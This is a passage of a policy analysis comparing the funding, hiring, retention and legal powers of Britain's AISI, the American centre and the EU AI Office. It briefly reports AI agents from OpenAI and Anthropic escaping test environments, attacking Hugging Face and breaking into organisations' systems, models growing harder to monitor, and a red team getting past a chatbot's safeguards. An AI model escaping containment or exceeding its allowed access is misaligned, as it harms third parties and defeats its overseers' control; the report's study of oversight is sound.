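Both AISI and CAISSI get most of their funding from public money that politicians vote or allocate, so their income depends on politicians' attention rather than on developers. In the United States, an authorisation sets how much Congress may spend on a body, and a separate appropriation provides the money. Even if H.R. 9363 became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the $20 million each year.

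The $20 million may reflect a spending ceiling rather than an estimate of what the work costs. Transformer reports that the House Appropriations Committee set a $20 million ceiling, that a procedural rule keeps bills from exceeding it, and that the rule stopped attempts to add more before they were formally introduced. Roll Call and FedScoop instead report that Obernolte offered his amendment and withdrew it. In either case, the committee approved a fifth of what the bill's sponsor thought was the right amount.

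The committee passed the bill unanimously, and in July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that the centre could use more resources. But as of 17 September, neither this bill nor the others in its package had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. In November the centre's budget was still $10 million a year.

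British budgets are more predictable. AISI knows its minimum planned funding for four years, which suits a body that needs years to build expertise. DSIT can also move some money between years, but it reserves the right to reallocate what a programme doesn't spend. A team that waits to hire the right virologist may lose the money for the salary, so it has a reason to spend it on something easier to buy.

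### Money from developers

Under a 1992 law, companies that apply to sell a new drug pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee, which now exceeds $4 million if the application includes clinical data. In return, the agency commits to review deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. The fees paid for more reviewers, and the typical time to approve a new drug roughly halved by the end of the 1990s.

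The deadlines may have made some decisions worse. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, but the finding resembles what happened when patent examiners had less time. The problem here is the deadlines rather than the fees, though companies that pay for a review will usually want a deadline in return.

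If 20 major AI releases a year had to cover AISI's £60 million, each would cost the developer £3 million, or about $4 million, which is close to the FDA's fee and small for a leading developer. But a drug company can't sell a drug without approval, whereas AISI and CAISI test models by agreement, so some developers would stop volunteering if they had to pay. A fee would also give developers a reason to call a new model an update. If there were only 12 releases one year, AISI would lose 40% of its income but still have to pay the same staff.

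Under the Digital Services Act, the EU charges companies rather than products. The Commission recovers the cost of supervising the largest online platforms and search engines through a yearly levy, based partly on how many users each has in the EU. Closer scrutiny doesn't raise a company's bill, and a company can't pay for a faster answer. But when only a few companies pay, each has a strong interest in keeping the total down.

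Each company also has a reason to go to court. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them on procedural grounds. It found that the Commission should have established its method for counting users in general legislation rather than in decisions addressed to individual companies. The court left the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this.

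For AI, the levy's design would be a bigger problem than the lawsuit was. The law caps each company's payment at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. An AI developer can lose money for years while building some of the world's most capable models. A levy on revenue would avoid this, even at a low rate. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could fund all of AISI with 0.16% of it.

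### Credits instead of cash

Developers can also contribute in kind. The British package in October included up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which let the holder run their models for free. The credits are for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and don't fund AISI's tests. The government is putting £100 million in cash into the lab.

The credits are probably worth less than that to the lab, which can't use them to hire a microbiologist or to run a rival's model, even if the rival's model would be better for the job. They probably cost the companies less too, because a developer sets the price of its own model and pays only for the computing when a partner uses it.

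Accepting credits from developers would also tempt an evaluation body's managers to run too many automated tests, because these would seem free while laboratory trials still cost money. A developer could then decline to renew its credits after a critical report. Evaluators already depend on developers for early access to models, and credits would give developers a second thing to withhold.

AISI can afford to pay for its own computing instead of relying on the companies it tests. Epoch AI's basic run on the Erdős problems used at most about $37,000 of computing per model. A hundred runs of that size would cost less than 5% of AISI's yearly budget, which is a low price for that independence. The argument is weaker for CAISI, which would have to spend more than a third of its appropriation on the same runs.

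The industry wants its testers to have more public money. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and techUK had asked for the increase in AISI's budget. A developer with good evidence benefits when other people trust the tester, like the developer of the 1% model in the earlier example. A company may also prefer to deal with a well-funded body that can't give it orders than with a regulator that can.

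### Who pays when every country benefits

Countries that would bear little of the harm are the most tempted to leave testing to other governments. Suppose the expected loss from unsafe models is 100 if none are caught, and spending C on tests reduces it to 100/C. The world as a whole does best to spend 10. If 49% of the harm would fall on the US and 9% on the UK, the US would spend 7 if it acted alone, and the UK would spend 3.

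If each country can use the other's findings, only their combined spending matters. Once the US has spent 7, another 1 from the UK would reduce British losses by only 0.16. The UK therefore spends nothing, and the total stays at 7. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser made a similar argument about military alliances in 1966 and concluded that the largest members would carry a disproportionate share of the cost.

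The opposite has happened in AI testing. The US spends an eighth as much as the UK, although it has the larger economy and most of the leading developers. One explanation is that Britain gets benefits from AISI that it doesn't have to share. techUK, for example, calls the institute a source of influence abroad, and British ministers get advice from their own experts. The model also works with the roles reversed, since the US would have no reason to add anything if the UK had already committed to spending 7.

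In the system cards that Transformer compared, OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding vulnerabilities but credited the American centre with none, so the US seems to benefit from British spending. But this doesn't show that the US spends little because Britain spends a lot. The American centre does some of its testing in classified settings, and Transformer reports that the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June, so it may have found flaws that aren't in the cards. Its appropriation was the same three years in a row, which neglect would explain as well as free-riding.

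A country can rely only so far on another country's evaluations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the US should be able to do what AISI does, given that the leading developers are American. A government also needs people who can judge another country's findings before it acts on them. British results may therefore give a country with almost no evaluators more reason to hire some.

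At the end of November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This could spare those countries the cost of building weak teams of their own, but it could also encourage them to let Britain pay instead of contributing.

An agreement between Britain and the US alone wouldn't raise total spending much. In the example, the two countries together bear 58% of the harm, so a joint budget would be 7.6 instead of 7, and the agreement would mainly change who pays. To get close to 10, they would need contributions from many more countries, or a levy on developers, who could pass the cost on to customers worldwide.

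## Why technical staff are scarce and what governments do about it

A bigger budget buys more expertise only if the right people will take the jobs. In September 2025 the EU's AI Office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Seven months after that deadline, Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cited a Commission official who put the total at about 145, an increase of about 20 rather than the planned 35.

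### Counting the evaluators in Brussels

Most of these people don't check safety claims. The office has six units, and two of them, one for compliance and one for safety, are responsible for enforcing the rules on AI agents (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The safety unit oversees the most capable models, and published counts of its staff range from 36 to over 40. Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) reported 36 just before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and tportal, citing Politico, reported 37 (*Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*). The Commission had already told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*). In late September the New York Times reported about 40 (Uuk,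 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The counts probably differ because they cover different people. The Commission employs permanent officials, contract staff and experts on loan from national governments, and some counts may leave out one of these groups. Growth in staff can't explain the gap, because the higher figures come from both before and after the lower ones.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a more useful total of 71 for the two units together, with about 40 more posts planned for 2027. Fortune (2026) puts the expansion at 38, presumably referring to the same recruitment. If the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Some of them will have new work, since the EU has also put the office in charge of AI systems that companies build on their own models. Bertuzzi's (2025) *EU’s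 AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the office had wanted 53 more staff for centralised enforcement and a supervised testing scheme.

In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, but he doesn't explain how it chose that number. It is more than four times the 36 people in the headlines and 2.25 times the 71 in the two units. The larger baseline seems fairer, because supervising these models includes legal work as well as testing. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked in European Business Review for over 200 people in the same two units by the end of 2025. He pointed to the 200 that the Commission had promised for enforcing the Digital Services Act, but that figure is weak evidence of how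 much work AI models create.

A rough calculation shows that the number of staff an office needs depends heavily on the assumed workload. Suppose there are 20 major releases a year, and eight people spend eight weeks on each. That comes to 1,280 weeks of work, or 32 full-time staff if each works 40 weeks a year. If they also spend half their time building tests and learning new methods, the office needs 64. If each review takes 16 weeks instead of eight, it needs 128, not counting lawyers or investigators. Targets of 80 and 160 are therefore both plausible.

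### Pay, passports and months of waiting

In 2025 the AI Office advertised jobs with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, another member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn over $1 million, and the Commission's fixed pay scales leave managers little room to offer more.

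The Commission also hires only EU citizens, and political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities narrows the choice further. Many European AI specialists have moved to the United States or work in cities such as London and Paris, so they would have to relocate to Brussels as well as take a pay cut.

Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. If a tenth of the remaining candidates dropped out each month, 53% would be left after six months. Those with the best alternatives are likely to leave first.

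Senior posts have taken even longer to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in EU policy, but no direct experience in AI safety. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant nine months after applications closed in December 2024. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford.

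### How Britain hired faster

AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them technical. A New York Times report from May 2026, republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, gave a figure of roughly 100 employees. AISI's budget had fallen by only 9%, so it probably hadn't lost more than half its staff. The lower figure may count only technical staff, in which case their number had grown slightly. If so, Britain has about two and a half times as many technical evaluators as the AI Office's safety unit has staff. Comparing all 250 AISI staff with the unit's 36 would put the ratio at about seven.

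AISI can pay more than typical civil service jobs, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, credits its freedom from much of the usual government bureaucracy for its success in recruiting. It is also in London, where many specialists already live. AISI gained these advantages at the same time, so nobody can say how much each has helped it recruit.

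Pay can't be the whole explanation, because AISI doesn't match developers' salaries either. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses), is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The AI Office could not have hired him unless he also had an EU passport. His team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and developers try to fix the weaknesses it finds. Such work presumably helps attract people to the institute.

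Public bodies also recruit from one another. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from AISI to the AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the EU's member states are building their own oversight teams from the same small pool. Private evaluators also want to hire these people.

### What extra money buys

Economists describe the supply of workers by its elasticity, η, which is roughly the percentage by which the number of willing people rises when pay rises by 1%. Suppose an agency pays all its specialists the same wage. To attract one more, it has to raise everyone's pay, so part of any new money goes to people it already employs. If the number of willing people is proportional to w^η, where w is the wage, and the budget is the wage times the headcount, then headcount rises with the budget to the power

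η/(1 + η).

The last column of the table shows what happens if the budget stays the same but twice as many people are eligible and willing at each wage.

| Elasticity of supply | Extra staff from doubling the budget | Rise in pay | Extra staff from doubling the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% | 26% |

Nobody seems to have measured η for AI evaluators. It is probably low in the short run, since a pay rise can't produce new experts within months, and higher over several years. An agency that wanted to grow from 71 specialists to 160 would have to multiply its payroll by 3.4 if η is 2, and by 11.4 if η is 0.5.

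A binding pay cap makes the problem worse. Once the agency has hired every specialist who will work at the capped wage, a bigger budget won't let it hire more. The agency will still spend the money, perhaps on lawyers, consultants or computing, so its headcount may grow while its evaluation expertise stays the same. But doubling the pool of specialists would let it hire twice as many at the capped wage, if it could afford them.

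The AI Office seems close to this situation, since it grew more slowly than it planned. Dropping the citizenship rule for technical jobs, or making offers within weeks, might then achieve more than extra funding. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain similarly told Politico that the Commission needs a different administrative approach as well as more resources.

An agency can also hire more people with the same budget by offering higher pay only to new recruits. In the example, suppose the agency could keep existing staff on their old wage and pay each newcomer only what it took to attract them. Doubling the budget would then increase staff by 84% instead of 59% at an elasticity of 2, and by 59% instead of 26% at an elasticity of 0.5. In practice, experienced evaluators who discovered that newcomers earned more would ask for the same pay or leave, so the gain would be smaller.

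### Giving experts something to decide

Officials also need a reason to learn. Gailmard and Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* (2007) models officials who choose whether to invest in expertise that is useful mainly in their government job. "Zealots" care which policy the government adopts, while "slackers" don't. If the legislature gives officials discretion to act on what they know, zealots have a reason to learn and to stay, but slackers don't because they gain nothing from better policy.

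Suppose learning a new testing method takes an official 10 units of effort, and they value a better decision at 30 units. They will learn it only if their findings determine the decision more than a third of the time. An official who expects superiors to ignore the findings won't learn the method, whatever the training budget. Officials also need to expect to keep the job long enough to use what they learn.

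The drawback is that this produces experts with strong opinions. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature has to accept some bias in its officials to get expertise.

Unlike in the model, developers also want the skill of evaluating AI. A tester at a public body may learn the latest methods just to get a better job later, even if nobody in government listens. Giving AI evaluators discretion therefore probably does more to keep them than to make them learn. Someone who turns down $1 million to stay on $120,000 must value the work highly, and would have much less reason to stay if their findings were ignored. The export-control order against Anthropic's models suggests that the American centre risks losing staff this way.

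A government that relies on such people should expect many of them to already hold firm views on AI risk. It can limit the effect of those views by deciding before testing which results would count as dangerous, leaving the testers to choose only how to look for them.

### Getting people to come, and to stay

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the American centre needs to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. These temporary posts suit people who would accept low pay for two years but not for a whole career.

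The problem is how soon technical staff leave. Suppose an evaluation body hires 30 specialists a year, and each needs six months to become useful. If they stay for two years, it has 45 useful specialists at any time. If they stay for three, it has 75, which is two thirds more, without needing more applicants. This gain is larger than the gain from doubling the budget at any elasticity in the table. The body would have to pay more in salaries, but a bonus for staying a third year could be a very good investment.

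Governments don't seem to publish how long their AI evaluators stay, so evidence on retention has to come from elsewhere. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of US bank regulators through their CVs. More of them left for the private sector during booms, and their stays had become shorter over time, especially among the more educated. AI is booming now, so public bodies should probably expect to lose people quickly. For example, Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined the AI Office in early 2025 and had left by the summer of 2026.

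Short stays are less wasteful in AI than in banking, however, because methods go out of date quickly. Someone who arrives from a developer this year knows newer methods than a colleague who left one three years ago. A sensible arrangement might be a permanent core of staff who maintain the tests and remember past cases, and a larger group that changes every two or three years.

Secondments, in which another employer lends a member of staff, are quicker to arrange than permanent jobs but usually end sooner. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 agreement that made it possible for AISI and its Australian counterpart to exchange staff. Exchanges spread methods between the two institutes but don't increase the total number of evaluators.

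The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and may appoint some of them to evaluate models. This is a way around the pay scales, but probably a small one. If each expert worked 20 days a year, the panel would do as much work as five or six full-time staff.

Training is slower than any of these measures, but it is the one that increases the number of qualified people. A good virologist or security researcher already has the rarest part of the skill and can learn how to test models. Many trainees will leave for better pay, so an agency that judged the programme only by its own retention might cancel it. But trainees who move to another public body or an outside evaluator are still checking developers' claims, so governments would do well to share the cost.

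### Moving between governments and developers

Much of the best knowledge of AI models comes from the companies that build them. Geoffrey Irving came to AISI from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, while Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety in the AI Office's unit, worked for Google. The think tank Centre for Future Generations counted more than 50 years of combined experience at leading developers among the people AISI hired in its first three months. These hires know which tests a developer normally runs, so they can notice when a result is missing.

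Evaluators who used to work for a developer may also have a stake in what they find, because they could still own shares in it. Uuk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list on the stock market. Regulators can remove this conflict fairly easily by requiring evaluators to sell their shares or by keeping them out of decisions about their old employer. But if a quarter of a team of 36 used to work for the same company, the second option would exclude nine people from decisions about it.

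Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to manage. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and the patents these examiners granted were of lower quality. Leniency toward possible employers is especially worrying for AI, where almost every company that an evaluator checks is one. Barring evaluators from decisions about a company once they have applied to it would come too late to prevent such leniency.

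The evidence from banking is more reassuring. Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was more intense, which doesn't fit the idea that officials earn jobs by being lenient. They thought it more likely that banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules.

The more likely pattern in AI may depend on the task. A tester who breaks a model's safeguards in six hours has shown a skill that developers pay for, so the hope of a job with a developer should make testers try harder. An official who decides that a company has crossed a danger threshold and must delay its release gains no such advantage and may annoy a future employer. The rules should therefore be stricter for people who judge test results than for those who run the tests.

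A ban on working for developers after leaving government would reduce the temptation to favour a future employer, but it would also make recruitment harder. Suppose someone serves for two years and must then wait a year before taking a job that pays $1 million a year, earning $120,000 while they wait. The ban costs them $880,000, or $440,000 for each year of service, which is several times the top salary in the AI Office's 2025 advertisements. A small agency might do better to assign cases at random, have a second person check each judgement, and keep records for later review by others.

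Developers sometimes pay for government experts directly. In January 2026 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* that a group of AI specialists would spend a year building tools for public services, with $1 million from Meta. The specialists don't test Meta's models, so this seems fairly harmless. The same funding for an evaluation body would be as risky as free credits, even if the developer had no say over the work.

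## Legal powers to obtain information, and authority to act on it

A public body can only judge the evidence it sees, however good its staff are. The EU's AI Office can order developers to hand over evidence, whereas AISI and CAISI have to ask for it. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, two years after the AI Act entered into force, and it can use them in steps of increasing severity.

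### What developers must write down

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training content, whether or not a regulator asks. If a provider used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model, it must also assess and reduce the most serious risks, unless the AI Office grants it a waiver. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that most leading developers have signed a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. Signatories must report serious incidents to the office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Meta didn't sign, so it must show in another way that it meets the same duties. Enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

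An official needs little expertise to confirm that a document exists, but a lot to notice what it leaves out or to judge whether Meta's alternative is as good as the code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter's signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about computing and test results.

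### Requests for information

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had already confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* on 26 August. The later date may come from her LinkedIn post the following weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines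 d'entreprises*.

Sources also differ on how binding the requests were. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq calls them legally binding, but adds that nobody has to answer a simple request under a related part of the Act, which covers AI systems. Both accounts could be right if, as Euractiv reports, companies have a legal duty to answer but the Commission must send a second request before it can fine them for not answering.

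Sources also disagree about the size of that fine. Mondaq puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, the same as for breaking the Act's main rules. Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million, but he may have confused two offences, since Mondaq gives those figures for misleading national authorities about an AI system. The lower maximum could give a developer a reason to withhold evidence. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in revenue has a file proving a serious violation, and the violation could cost it $1.5 billion. If the fine for refusing to hand over the file were at most $500 million, refusing could save the developer $1 billion. If the two maximums were equal, it would have much less reason to refuse.

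In August the office asked some of the leading developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside advice on safety, and how they monitor models after release. It sent separate questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. Judging the answers takes much more staff time than sending the requests. If two specialists each spent two weeks on every reply, 30 replies would take 120 weeks of work, or three full-time staff for a year.

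The EU AI Office next asked about incidents. In July OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office requested information after it found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), on 6 November it sent them more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

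Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) adds that Brussels admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site for sharing software. So even a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that the regulator will hear about an incident. The office has other sources, including a tool for whistleblowers and a channel through which companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. But Virkkunen also said that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, in which case the office can't get that information by requesting it from them.

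### The Commission's own tests

If a developer's answers are insufficient, or if the EU's scientific panel raises a formal alert about a model, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission can demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that host it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logging, so the developer can't see which tests the evaluators run and prepare for them next time.

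The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline, so someone must know what to ask for before the test begins. If an official requests only the access that ordinary customers get and the model refuses to help with a weapon, the official can't tell whether the model is unable to help or a safeguard blocked the answer. Testing a version without safeguards would distinguish these cases. Looking for hidden objectives may require access to the model's weights and specialists who can interpret them.

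The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months, as many of the most experienced evaluators probably have. It also needs somewhere safe to keep the weights. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the German news site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. In December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, so it doesn't seem to have used this power on either company.

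Legal power in Europe may not be enough to get access to an American model. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, which the US government had restricted abroad. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that an EU official told AFP this could happen again. ENISA wasn't using Article 92, but if the EU orders a developer to give access and the US government forbids it, the developer has to disobey one of them.

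### Corrective measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and, Christoph explains, make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before finishing its investigation if the initial evidence suggests that the developer broke the law.

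To use these powers well, officials need to be able to predict whether a remedy will work. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could claim to have fixed a problem or switched to a different model. An official would have to find out whether the new model has the same weakness. Pandit suggested that regulators could require restrictions on a model's internet access until the developer has dealt with the problem. Such restrictions would be easier to check than a promise to train the model better.

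Fines need evidence that holds up when other experts challenge it. A developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. Outside technical experts it hires can see most of the Commission's file without redactions. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine, and each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of about ten years. The evaluators who ran the tests may have left long before a case ends, and the model may no longer be in use. The office therefore needs careful record-keepers as well as people who can break safeguards.

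It also isn't clear that these powers cover incidents during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that the rules therefore leave Europeans unprotected during testing. The Commission replies that a provider's duties begin with a large training run, and says it can act if a loss of control during testing affects the EU market. Unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, and say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

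### Filing reports in California and New York

Two American states also require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 operations to train a model, and its stricter duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but say it requires faster incident reports and more detailed safety plans.

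| | EU, for signatories of the code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Other disclosures | Technical documentation, training-data summary | Public safety plan, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | More detailed public safety plan |
| Main reader | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
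| Can the reader demand to test the model? | Yes | No | Apparently not |

California's quarterly summaries are valuable because they cover models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders may not know about. But the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, mainly prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. If a summary calls the risk low, the office can't check that claim without access to the model. In New York, the people who read companies' submissions will at least work for a regulator that examines companies, though they will probably need AI specialists too.

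SB 53 relies partly on people outside the regulator to check developers' claims. Anyone can read the published safety plans, and employees can report a false statement to the state's attorney general with legal protection against retaliation. An employee who saw the original test results may be better able to check a summary of them than an official who sees only the summary.

In California, a developer that breaks its own published plan can be liable for up to $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns that much in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of yearly revenue, equals 11 days' revenue. If such a company gained $150 million from a false claim, the EU's fine would meet the earlier condition for deterrence as long as the regulator caught at least 10% of such claims. California's fine for a single violation would be too small to deter the company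 even if the state caught every violation, so the state has to rely on lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation.

### Whether AISI would learn more with legal powers

AISI can run tests that California can't, but only if developers agree. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release, and intervene when it identifies harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Institute believes AISI has world-class technical capacity but is disconnected from regulatory action. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) also proposes a regulator for the most advanced AI, and notes that the government elected in 2024 had promised to fill this regulatory gap but hadn't yet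 done so.

The argument against giving a regulator authority to act on the information it obtains is that developers may be more open with a body that can't punish them. NASA has run an aviation scheme based on this idea since the 1970s, collecting confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about their own mistakes. NASA can't punish the people who report, and the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them promptly.

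More information doesn't always make people safer, however. Suppose a developer knows of ten weaknesses. It voluntarily tells AISI about eight and fixes four of them. It would tell a regulator about only five but would have to fix all five, so more weaknesses would be fixed even though the regulator knew about fewer. If the developer instead fixed six of the eight it told AISI about, the voluntary arrangement would be better.

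The aviation scheme also works partly because the FAA can punish pilots who say nothing. Britain could copy this by leaving AISI's testers as they are and giving a separate regulator the power to compel access when a developer refuses it. Developers would need to know which findings AISI would pass to the regulator, or they would treat the two as one body. This arrangement seems better than relying on goodwill alone, which could disappear the first time AISI's findings delayed an important release.

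AISI also has more influence in government than the Ada Lovelace Institute's description suggests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer reports that AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre. This influence can get a finding to a minister quickly, but it depends on personal relationships and the government of the day.

### CAISSI and the White House

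CAISSI shows how quickly that sort of influence can disappear. The centre seems to have had little say when the US government took Anthropic's models offline, although its director had reportedly been briefed on their technical capabilities. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. Others complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. National security can justify keeping some results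 secret, since a detailed account of how a model attacks computers could help attackers, but it is a weaker reason to stop publishing every assessment.

By November the centre still wasn't publishing. It had lost two directors since April, one within days of being hired, and the head of its parent institute was running it temporarily. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reports. Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions about dangers such as biological weapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

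Both could be right. A finding has little value if nobody acts on it, so a route to the White House could make the same tests more useful. But if the centre doesn't publish its findings, outsiders can't tell whether officials acted on them, ignored them or changed them. AISI is also close to its government, but developers credit its discoveries in their system cards, so readers would notice if those credits stopped. An informal arrangement also doesn't protect anyone from being overruled or dismissed.

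The House bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre would also establish its role in law and require a study of whether it needs more authority. Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's aim of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. A move could give the centre more sympathetic leadership, but its findings still wouldn't bind anyone unless Congress gave them legal force.

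### Whether powers bring expertise with them

A test prevents harm only if the evaluators have access to the model, they find the danger, and somebody acts on what they find. If each step has its own probability, the chance of success is the product of all three. The figures in this table are invented, but they reflect the differences between the three bodies.

| | Access | Detection | Action | Chance of success | With perfect detection |
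|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 95% | 40% | 90% | 34% | 86% |
| AISI | 80% | 80% | 50% | 32% | 40% |
| CAISSI | 80% | 70% | 10% | 6% | 8% |

On these figures, better evaluators would be worth far more to the AI Office than to the other two. CAISSI would gain more from raising the chance of action from 10% to 20%, which would double its success rate, than from hiring perfect evaluators.

The EU's powers seem to have attracted some expertise. Since 2024 the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, gained a panel of outside experts, started building secure test environments and planned more posts for 2027. But much of this came late and some is still only planned, although the Act gave the Commission two years' notice of when enforcement would start. AISI built a larger technical team without any powers, helped by better pay and fewer restrictions on nationality. So powers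 alone don't bring in expertise, and a body without them can attract experts if its work has influence. The departures from CAISSI suggest that experts are harder to keep when their findings are ignored, though political interference may also have driven people out.

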